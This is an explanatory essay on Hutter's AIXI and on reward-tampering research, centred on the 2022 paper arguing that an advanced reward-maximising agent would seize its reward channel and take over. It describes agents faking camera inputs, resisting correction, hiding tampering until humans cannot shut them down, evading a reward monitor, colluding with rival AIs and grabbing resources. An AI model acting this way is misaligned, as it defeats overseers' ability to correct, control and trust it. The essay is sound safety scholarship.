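# Marcus Hutter, AIXI and the danger of reward-seeking agents

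## What is AIXI, and what had Hutter said about risk before 2022?

Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist with a background in physics. His best-known work is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which he published in 2000. AIXI begins with no knowledge of the world, learns from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. In a 2022 paper, Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably seize control of its own reward, with catastrophic results for humanity. By then Hutter had been writing about parts of that problem for at least fifteen years, and his answers had varied.

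Hutter got the idea for AIXI outside academia. He spent four and a half years at a software company, where he worked on image interpolation, which fills in detail missing from a coarse picture, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast in the episode *Marcus Hutter* (2020). He wondered what the best possible method would be, and decided that it should find the simplest picture that gives back the original when coarsened. This led him to think about simplicity in general. He later became a senior researcher at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and had moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra by the time of IDSIA's notice *Two talks by Prof Markus Hutter* (2009). He joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Professor Marcus Hutter*. His own site, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, lists both the DeepMind post and an honorary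 professorship at ANU.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training or designing an agent to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number the agent receives as a measure of how well it is doing. In chess, the designer might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move, and leave the agent to discover that giving up a pawn now can help it win forty moves later. RL is attractive because the designer only has to score results and doesn't need to know how to achieve them.

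Most RL methods rely on simplifying assumptions. A common one is that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's next action, so the agent can forget the past. Another is that the agent can recover from any mistake. Hutter objected to the second in the Fridman interview, saying that one inattentive second while driving can ruin the rest of a life. His own theory, universal AI, drops both assumptions. It is about agents that act optimally in any environment a computer program could describe, without knowing in advance which one they are in. AIXI is the theory's central agent.

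### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, it takes an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. AIXI stores the full history of these exchanges.

To choose well, the agent needs a world-model, a hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. Hutter took his method from Ray Solomonoff, who had published a general theory of prediction in 1964. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis if, given the agent's past actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards that the agent has received. A single wrong output rules a program out permanently. Shorter programs count for more, since a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$ and each extra bit halves the weight.

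Suppose two programs fit the whole history equally well, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, a ratio of 8 to 1. If no other program fits, AIXI gives the shorter program a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can press one of two buttons. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The 13-bit program predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.89, for pressing left and 1/9 × 5, or about 0.56, for pressing right, so AIXI presses left. If the 13-bit program predicted 10 for the right button instead of 5, the expected reward for pressing right would rise to about 1.11, and AIXI would press right. An improbable hypothesis can therefore determine what AIXI does if enough reward depends on it.

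With many cycles to go, the same calculation becomes a tree. A perfect chess player looks ahead to the end of the game, assuming at each turn that the opponent will make the move that hurts most. AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life in the same way, except that where the chess player assumes the worst reply, AIXI averages over the replies its hypotheses predict. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put the whole agent on one line:

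$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ its length in bits, and $U$ a universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that turn the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ into the observations $o_1 \ldots o_m$ and the rewards $r_1 \ldots r_m$.
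- The square bracket is the total reward from the current cycle, $k$, to the last one, $m$.
- The remaining sums average over what the environment might send back. Each "max" picks the best action at a later step, and "arg max" returns the action to take now.

Hutter said in the interview that AIXI explores the right amount because it weighs all the hypotheses and plans far enough ahead. It has no separate rule for when to explore and when to use what it knows.

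No computer can run the formula, because the last sum requires a list of the programs that fit, and a program that has printed nothing so far may be stuck for ever or about to print the right answer. A search can find shorter and shorter programs that match the data, but, as Hutter explained to Fridman, you can never know whether a still shorter and slower one remains. In his chapter *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter described a cut-down version called AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits, allows each one $t$ steps per cycle, and requires a proof that the program never overstates the reward it can expect. The work per cycle is still of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and at 100 bits $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. Computers can run a much rougher approximation, which uses a data compressor in place of the search through programs and random sampling in place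 of full planning. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

Hutter therefore offers AIXI as a gold standard for judging real systems. Its formula contains no term for the intended task. A teacher may give reward for clean dishes, but AIXI maximises the reward $r$, which it receives from the environment just as it receives camera images. A program that accurately predicts the teacher's behaviour will also predict what the teacher does when frightened, or what happens to the reward once somebody else holds the button that delivers it. If frightening the teacher or changing who holds the button leads to a larger total reward, the formula selects that action. Gaining reward by interfering with the process that delivers it, instead of doing the intended task, is called reward tampering or wireheading.

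### Teachers, threats and drugs, 2000 to 2012

Danger is not prominent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the paper that introduced AIXI. In the introduction, Hutter wrote that AI systems should have the goal of being useful to humans. His closing list of "big questions" is about non-computable physics, evolution and consciousness.

In the 2007 chapter, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He called this "a general sociological problem which successful AI will cause" and said it was not specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. He was less worried about an agent tampering with its own reward channel. He thought AIXI might hack the channel directly where there are no humans to manipulate and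 reward serves the agent's survival, but that it would probably resist, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs".

The comparison to hard drugs only applies to reward hacks that harm the agent. People avoid hard drugs because they would have to live with the damage to their bodies, but an agent that rewires its reward and keeps its power supply running does itself no such damage. Hutter's concession is also a large one, because threatening the person who gives the reward is interference with the process that delivers it.

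He returned to these questions in two papers dated February 2012. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, released into society and rewarded partly for its battery level and physical condition and partly by teachers. He wrote that some of the questions this raised were "imperative to be rigorously investigated before risking this experiment". He asked whether the robot would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its reward system, and answered "Likely no", because an early death would leave little long-term reward, but he referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on agents that can feed themselves false observations. He listed manipulating or threatening teachers among the behaviours to consider, and left open whether pure reward maximisers would be friendly or would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers".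 He hoped that mathematics could settle such questions, since AIXI is defined exactly.

The second paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), has the darker forecast. It considers what would follow if machines began to build ever more capable machines. Hutter wrote that people might choose the goals of the first ones, "but ultimately we will lose control", because those machines would build others. Resources would run short, and agents bent on acquiring them would do better than the rest and soon become the majority. If the machines only turned a fixed amount of matter into better computers, ordinary humans outside the machine society would watch something they could not understand. If the machines kept converting more matter, people would compete with them for it and lose. They could at best flee until the expansion caught up with them, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence".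 Hutter admitted that his predictions were speculative and set aside the question of whether any of these futures was desirable.

In that account the threat comes from selection among many competing agents, and it doesn't require any agent to tamper with anything. Yet in the same paper Hutter repeated his earlier views that a single reward maximiser would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers but probably not hack its own reward.

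### The answer on hacking changes, 2016 to 2020

Four years later, Hutter had dropped the second of those answers. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that RL "does not work well for generally intelligent agents", because such agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. This is compatible with the 2012 view, since an incentive to hack can be outweighed. But someone who still expected AIXI to turn down the drug would be unlikely to give the drug as the reason RL fails.

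Tom Everitt, who worked with Hutter at ANU and later at DeepMind, became his main collaborator on the subject. In 2016 they proposed value reinforcement learning, in which the agent pursues high utility rather than high reward. It has to learn the utility function, which scores outcomes, and uses the reward signal as evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter also constrained the agent's actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. They defined the constraint in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list in advance which actions count as wireheading.

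In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Hutter and two co-authors studied what an agent does if it can rewrite its own goals. They proved that the result depends on how the agent scores the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by whatever utility function it will have at that time, so its best move is to install one that gives every possible history the top score of 1. An "ignorant" agent plans as if rewriting itself had no effect on its later behaviour, so it has no preference about doing so and may do it. Either agent can rewrite its goals and still be perfectly rational by its own standard.

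Hutter also co-wrote a review of the safety literature in 2018. He returned to the subject of reward on the Lex Fridman Podcast, using the example of a lift controller from a standard RL textbook. If the controller is rewarded for keeping waiting times short, it picks everybody up and never lets them out. If time spent inside the lift is also penalised, it stops serving the top floor, because the trip isn't worth it on average. This is a different fault from tampering, since the lift is optimising exactly the score its designer specified. Hutter said that people should reward a household robot as they go along, and that this should work reasonably well while the robot stays below human level. It "becomes critical" around human level, much as rewards become less effective on children as they grow up. He did not present any of this as a change of view.

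### The reward tampering paper

The fullest treatment was *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which Everitt and Hutter wrote with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021. They asked whether very capable RL agents would always find a way around the task, or whether a designer could take away the reason to look for one.

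They looked for instrumental goals, meaning things an agent pursues as a means to reward. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. To find such goals, they drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For example, if no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the reward program to the reward, then altering the program cannot be an instrumental goal. If there is such a chain, the diagram shows only that the goal is possible.

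Tampering comes in two kinds. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or corrupts the feedback that trains the program. In *input tampering*, it leaves the program alone and feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might use a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

A small grid world shows the first kind. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. Two squares also flip the reward settings for rocks and diamonds when the agent steps on them. A standard RL agent behaving optimally sets both to +1 and then collects everything.

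The remedy for this is to have the agent judge future plans by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose laboratory Hutter had worked, and who needed it in 2007 for a theoretical machine able to rewrite all of its own code. In symbols the change is tiny. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time, and $R$ the resulting reward. An agent choosing at time $k$ would ordinarily maximise the first of these sums, and under the new principle maximises the second:

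$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent now gains nothing by planning to rewrite the function tomorrow, because it uses today's function to score what happens tomorrow. The hedonistic agent of 2016 instead scored future outcomes with the function it would have by then.

This creates a new difficulty. If the user later corrects the function, the agent's future self will work towards something else, perhaps clearing away the rocks it has just gathered. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its present function from correction. An agent that plans as though it would keep the present function throughout has no such reason. The paper also covers two designs that learn what the user wants. One treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. The other works out which reward function the user would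 have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe course of action, and pursues that. In the grid world the optimal behaviour differs sharply:

| Design | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Standard RL | Sets both rewards to +1, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, foresees correction | Avoids the user and the settings, gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores future correction | Leaves the settings alone, does not avoid the user, gathers diamonds |
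| Learns from the user's corrections | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then pursues the intended goal |
| Asks what the user would have set | Predicts that the answer is diamonds and pursues them |

The agent in the second row never tampers with the settings, but it still resists correction and does the wrong job. An agent that learns from the user has reason to seek more information about what the user wants. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might get the information by forceful interrogation.

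None of this stops input tampering. In a second grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera. It fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the unaltered reward program gives it full reward. The four authors turned to Bill Hibbard's 2012 suggestion to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has covered its camera still needs to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see once the camera is uncovered. This works only if the reward program can read those beliefs correctly and if observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going.

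They concluded that designers can combine these principles, and that under reasonable assumptions the resulting agents have no instrumental goal to tamper with reward, however capable they become. They did not expect locking away or encrypting the reward process to be as reliable, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences.

The proofs depend on their assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to alter it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate. The proofs also don't show how to specify a good reward function, so the lift that never lets anyone out would still meet their standard. The designs are theoretical, and the authors wrote that the next step was to turn the principles into practical algorithms and test them in settings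 where tampering is possible. They thanked Michael Cohen, among others, for comments.

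## Why did the 2022 paper conclude that a reward-seeking agent would be catastrophic?

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors had looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) worked out what would happen without such a design. Michael Cohen, the lead author, was a doctoral student at Oxford, where he worked with Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning. The paper starts from an ambiguity in reward. People give an agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to find out what. One possible answer is that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

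The argument that this ambiguity leads to catastrophe rests on six assumptions. Cohen explained them in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defended them in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of the assumptions lead to tampering, and the other two lead from tampering to a contest for resources that people lose.

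### The magic box

Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits off the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write down in advance how the world will respond to everything the agent might do, so the agent has to learn how its actions change the number.

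The lift controller that never let anyone out was following a badly chosen score. The magic box's score is perfect by stipulation, so any failure that remains must have another cause. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it implies that a designer could avoid the trouble by thinking harder about the reward. Typing in "make the world better" wouldn't help either. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions as the sentence intends, though he did not call it impossible. Until somebody finds a way, some physical process has to carry information about the goal to the agent.

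After a while the agent has a record of rewards to explain. One explanation, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that reward equals the number the box displays. Another, which he calls the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera captures. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have been equal at every step, so both models fit the record perfectly. The agent can never learn which is correct from more data of the same sort.

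A sheet of paper will. Suppose, as an illustration, that the box reads 0.6 and the agent puts a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the lens:

| | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step so far | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The distal model has now made a wrong prediction, so the agent drops it. The equipment computes the reward from the camera's image, so every test in which the two numbers differ will favour the camera. The agent will then work to maximise the number the camera sees, as Cohen and Hutter wrote in an article for The Conversation. The argument doesn't require a magic box. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, the camera detects human smiles and the agent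 glues a photograph of a smiling person over it.

### Four assumptions that lead to tampering

An agent has to think of the proximal model before it can test it. Cohen therefore assumes, first, that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would. If people can think of the proximal model, such an agent can too. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game 50 times and then moves on to the next. To do well, it must use its first few attempts to work out what scores points. Real-world work is often similar, and Cohen's essay gives the example of a therapist who has to find out what is making a patient depressed. Cohen allows that the assumption may fail for narrow tasks, where an agent can perform well without working out its goal as it goes along.

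The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, which leads it to test its two hypotheses. Advanced agents need not plan this way, and Cohen has designed one that doesn't. His pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome among the world-models it still finds plausible. But he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that plan rationally, unless someone deliberately builds a different kind.

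Some invented numbers show what such planning involves. Suppose the box reads 0.6 and will go on reading 0.6. If the proximal model is right, tampering would yield 1 per step, a gain of 0.4 each time. Making the test costs 0.6, which is one step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability $p$ and has $N$ steps ahead of it, the test is worth making when

$$p \times 0.4 \times N > 0.6$$

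| Probability of the proximal model | Steps ahead | Expected gain from testing | Worth a cost of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | No |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | No |

In the first row, the agent is 99% sure that the proximal model is wrong, and it still has overwhelming reason to test it. In Cohen's example of a pointless test, one hypothesis is a billion times less likely than its rival, and the agent cares about only the next five rewards. With the numbers above, either condition alone is enough to prevent the test. The remaining two assumptions about tampering rule out both conditions.

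Assumption 3 is that the agent has no inductive bias, or built-in preference, towards the distal model so strong that it dismisses the proximal model without testing it. The agent doesn't have to favour the proximal model. With a million steps ahead, giving it a probability of two in a million would be enough to make a test worthwhile.

Cohen admits that the assumption probably fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "the world is a chessboard, and reward comes from winning" is short, while the proximal hypothesis has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. A chess program would also struggle to run the experiment, because it would have to affect the people watching through its choice of moves.

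By contrast, Cohen argues, an agent that does useful work in the physical world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so adding "and reward is what this camera sees" makes that model only slightly more complex. One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the bias in by covering the camera with paper a few times and pressing a button to signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still work with a small change: reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought that a long series of such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignored it, and said he would like people to find out whether it would.

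In AIXI, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, which gives an idea of how strong the bias would have to be. In the example with a million steps, the agent would skip the test if the proximal program were 20 bits longer than the distal one. With a billion steps, the difference would have to be 30 bits. The bias needed to deter the agent therefore grows only slowly as the future gets longer, and 20 or 30 bits is not much in a description of the world. Whether the assumption holds for a real system depends on how that system represents cameras, boxes and rewards. Cohen reasons about which description ought to be shorter, but does not measure the bias of any trained system.

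Assumption 4 is that the agent gives up little by experimenting. Cohen writes in his essay that denying this means claiming that nothing a brilliant agent might try would test the question with less sacrifice. He thinks anyone who claims this about a particular setting should have to prove it. But he agrees that the assumption fails for a sufficiently myopic agent (the second row of the table), one that cares only about reward in the near future, because a test uses up a larger part of the time it cares about. The assumption also fails for an agent that has stopped learning, since it can't use the result. Cohen doubts that developers will accept either limit without a good reason, because long-term planning and continued learning are both useful.

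### From tampering to a contest for energy

An agent with paper over its camera is useless but not yet dangerous. Cohen compared the difference to animal training in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). A dog trained with treats does what you want until it finds the treat cupboard, but a bear trained in the woods with a bag of treats will probably take the bag by force.

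Assumption 5 is that an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions probably has some way to take power. Those actions can seem limited. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, quotes the paper's example of an agent that can only print text for a human operator. It might trick the operator into giving it more direct control. With an internet connection, it could start other programs that nobody monitors, and one of these could buy, steal or build a robot to replace the operator and give the agent high rewards. Cohen accepts that the assumption can fail if the designers physically seal the agent in with its operator and the agent cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens.

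The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won. In his essay, Cohen defines "sufficiently advanced" as capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to, and says the assumption effectively claims only that this idea is coherent. He does not expect AI of human ability to threaten everyone's survival, except by helping to create something more advanced. The argument therefore leaves open whether such an agent will exist. In the interview, Cohen thought it plausible, though not particularly likely, that such an agent would take another 80 years to arrive.

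An agent that seeks only a 1 on its camera would still have a use for the rest of the world, because it has a long future of reward to protect. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its chance of keeping maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a million steps ahead and would lose all its reward if its defences failed. The improvement would then add about 0.9 to its expected reward, less than the reward for a single step. The agent would still make the improvement, however much energy it took, because nothing in its objective penalizes using energy. Cohen said it was unclear how a designer would build in the human sense that using energy is bad.

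The agent's energy use would matter to people, who need energy to grow food. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that might damage the camera, and conclude that people would have to compete with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". The agent wouldn't need to hate anyone for this to happen. But according to Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, Cohen told the news site Motherboard that with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen". In Hutter's 2012 forecast, people lost out because many machines competed with one another for resources, whereas in this argument a single agent is enough.

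### Would the agent sit quietly?

A wireheaded agent that cares about the distant future has to deal with threats that a contented addict would ignore. The podcast's hosts asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't seal off its surroundings, hold pieces of paper up to its camera and leave everybody alone. He replied, "But what if a comet comes?" According to the University of Oxford summary, a heroin addict's judgement also suffers, whereas an agent that feeds itself reward can plan as well as it did before. Hutter's 2007 comparison with hard drugs does not hold in this respect.

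One of the hosts objected that an agent able to build a defence against comets could surely alter the memory cell that stores its reward, which is far easier than taking over the world. Cohen agreed that it might, but said it would also have to take over the world. Someone would notice an agent that had only set its own reward to the maximum, and would shut it down. The agent can foresee this, so the hack alone has a poor long-term return.

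That reply also makes early warning less likely. As long as people can still switch the agent off, it would lose reward by doing anything that looks like tampering. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that something much smarter than people would presumably avoid arousing suspicion while they could still shut it down, and that testing it would not help much. The argument predicts that an agent too weak to take over will behave well, so such behaviour isn't evidence against the argument.

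The other host wondered whether the difference between the distal and proximal models mattered, since any agent with a long-term goal has a reason to stop people interfering. Cohen conceded that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power too, but it would use that power to raise the number on the box, which by definition tracks how good the world is. If the reward came from a person reporting how satisfied they were, an agent that cared about real satisfaction would have a reason not to take over, because the person might object, while an agent that cared only about the report could take control of it.

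Cohen's reply to the quiet-addict objection is convincing for an agent with a long horizon, and he accepts that a sufficiently myopic one should not behave this way. It is less certain how much energy the long-horizon agent would use. Cohen said it wouldn't take its own computer apart because, once reward is almost completely safe, the chance of something going wrong makes untried actions less attractive. The same caution applies to building vast new defences. The agent would use all the available energy only if each new project removed more risk than it created.

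### Would rival AIs hold it back?

Cohen argues that having many capable AIs would not keep any one of them in check if they were all long-term reward maximisers. Suppose people build AIs somewhat more capable than themselves to guard against one that is more capable still. The four assumptions about tampering would apply to the guards too, so they would take control of their own rewards if they could. The most advanced agent could offer to do this for them by creating a helper that takes over the world and gives each of them maximal reward for ever, as long as they don't raise the alarm. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

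If two agents are equally matched, he expects them to split the world's energy between themselves and leave nothing for people. Each would lose less by sharing than by risking a fight, and a defence against comets would protect both of their cameras.

A designer could try to prevent the bargain by rewarding one AI for thwarting the other. Cohen thinks this would be unstable. He compared it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court, hoping the balls will collide over the basket every time. As soon as one player slips, the other scores. He said he offered this comparison "without real justification", and it is the weakest part of his reply. It shows how a balance might fail, but not that it would fail before people could make use of it. The bargain would also offer much less to a guard that imitates people, or one that cares only about the next hour, than a promise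 of reward for ever offers a reward-seeking agent. Cohen himself regards both as safer designs. His reply therefore rules out protection by other agents of the same dangerous kind, but leaves open whether different kinds could provide it.

### How strongly the authors put it

The paper concludes that, if its assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent "would likely intervene in the provision of goal-information, with catastrophic consequences", in a passage that Tangermann quotes. Cohen and Hutter's article for The Conversation, which The Decoder republished under both their names, opens more bluntly, saying that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They then mention "a handful of plausible assumptions", and they repeat the last two, about gaining power and beating humans, just before concluding that there would be no energy left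 for people to survive. Hutter therefore put his name to the prediction of human extinction as well as to the analysis of tampering.

The best-known version of this conclusion is Cohen's alone. He wrote on Twitter that under "the conditions we have identified", "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely", and called this a much stronger conclusion than that of any previous publication. In the first post of the thread, which Greek Reporter (2022) reproduced, he described those conditions as "a few (very plausible) assumptions".

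A conclusion that depends on six plausible assumptions can still be uncertain. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 53% chance that all six held. At 80% each, the chance would be 26%. The word "likely" in the tweet describes what happens if the conditions are met, but a reader who misses the opening words will take it as an unconditional prediction.

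Osborne's own reason for thinking the bleak scenario realistic, which he gave to MPs, doesn't involve reward. He said that AI is an attempt to bottle what let humans change the face of the Earth, and that if it succeeds it will pose as much risk to people as people posed to the dodo. At the same hearing, Cohen limited the danger to long-term planners that use a learned model of the world, and said he did not expect this outcome from systems that only make predictions. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extended the concern beyond RL, arguing that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

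## How was the paper received, and do the objections succeed?

Most people learned of the paper from a headline in Motherboard, Vice's technology site, "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", which left out the paper's assumptions and the word "likely". DeepMind asked the site to remove the company's name. In Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, a spokesperson says DeepMind "was not involved in this work". The company said it was an "error" for the paper to list DeepMind as Hutter's affiliation, and that he had worked on it only in his university role. It declined to say whether it agreed with the conclusions. Cohen asked for a similar correction, but Motherboard corrects headlines only for factual errors, and Hutter did work at DeepMind.

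Two AI ethics researchers whom Google had fired responded on Twitter. Timnit Gebru wrote that she had once asked Google whether she could sign a critical paper under another affiliation, and "was met with laughter". Margaret Mitchell wrote that Google had claimed full say over what they published. These complaints about Google's conduct don't bear on whether the paper's argument is sound. The common complaint that extinction scenarios distract people from AI's existing harms doesn't bear on it either.

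### Cohen's 35%

Later in 2022, Cohen entered an essay for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. It had asked how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he listed the ways people might survive AI that is capable of taking over the world. He deliberately gave each one an optimistic probability:

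| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban the dangerous kind of agent and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group stops everybody else, using conventional means or weaker AI | 15% |
| One group stops everybody else, using a very advanced AI that turns out safe | 13% |
| Fewer than ten developers ever run such agents carelessly | 3% |
| Careless developers run them, but every agent breaks at least one of the six assumptions | 10% |

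The figures add up to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding them assumes the routes never overlap, which is the most favourable case for survival. If the five routes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 48%. The arithmetic is correct, so any dispute has to be about the five figures.

Behind the last row are Cohen's figures for the separate assumptions. For each one, he estimated the chance that it fails for at least a given share of the careless developers' agents:

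| Assumption | Chance that it fails, and for what share of agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses about reward at least as well as a human | 10% for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. Plans rationally and values information | 40% for at least 40%; 10% for 80%; 5% for 90% |
| 3. Has no overwhelming bias against the proximal model | 25% for at least 35%; 10% for 75%; 3% for 90% |
| 4. Can test the two models cheaply | 30% for at least 30%; 10% for 70%; 3% for 90% |
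| 5. Has some way to take power | 15% for at least 10% |
| 6. Beats weaker opponents | 5% for at least 1% |

Cohen's 10% is a separate judgement, not a calculation from these figures. It is low because a single agent that satisfies all six assumptions is enough for disaster. If ten developers each run one agent, and each agent independently has an 80% chance of breaking at least one assumption, the chance that all ten do so is about 11%.

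But the agents may not be independent. If an assumption fails because of something general about how training works, it could fail for all ten agents at once. Anyone who gave that a 49% chance would bring the total to 100%, and Cohen's minimum probability of catastrophe would fall to zero. The 35% therefore can't settle an argument with somebody who thinks Cohen has misunderstood training.

Part of Cohen's pessimism comes from his low opinion of existing safety proposals, including the belief-based reward that Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors put forward to prevent input tampering. In a paper Hutter also co-authored, Cohen calls this reward "unworkable for general settings", arguing that the designers would have to write a perfect world-model by hand. Everitt and colleagues required only that the reward program read the agent's beliefs correctly, so Cohen's objection is only as strong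 as his doubt that anyone could write such a program for a model the agent has learned itself.

Cohen is more persuasive on monitoring. Suppose the designers never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's world-model starts predicting rewards of 1, the designers know it expects to tamper with its reward, and they can shut it down. But if they train the agent to avoid setting off this alarm, it has a reason to take control of its reward and keep it just low enough to go undetected.

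### Does training create a desire for reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had published the main objection a few months earlier in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming something the agent wants. A simple version of the RL update shows why:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

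Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal settings, $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$, and $R$ for the reward that followed. A high reward makes the same action more likely next time. The training program does the multiplication, and the network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input or have any concept of it. In a well-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin had always been on the right, the agent learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

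This leaves AIXI untouched, because AIXI maximises reward by definition. Turner's point is that a trained network may not work like AIXI at all.

Cohen replied that an agent can't be extremely good at collecting reward in general without trying to collect it. He agreed that a chess program could simply try to win, but said that an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar video games has to find out what scores points. His opponents answered on Twitter that people do this by starting with ideas about what counts as success in a game and then adjusting them. Cohen said this is the same thing, because an agent that takes reward as evidence of success, looks for where it comes from and acts to get more of it is deliberately optimising reward. He uses "reward" to mean any observation the agent treats as evidence about its goal.

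He is right about video games, because an agent that ignored the score would play badly, however it described its aims. His next step is weaker. He says that an agent that had learned this strategy in new games would at least consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. That could happen, but an agent could also treat scores as the goal only in games.

One commenter on the essay argued this point using the example of a monk. The monk can predict that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and that taking it would shift his goals towards the drug. He declines it for that reason, with no wish to act on his hypothesis about reward even though it is correct.

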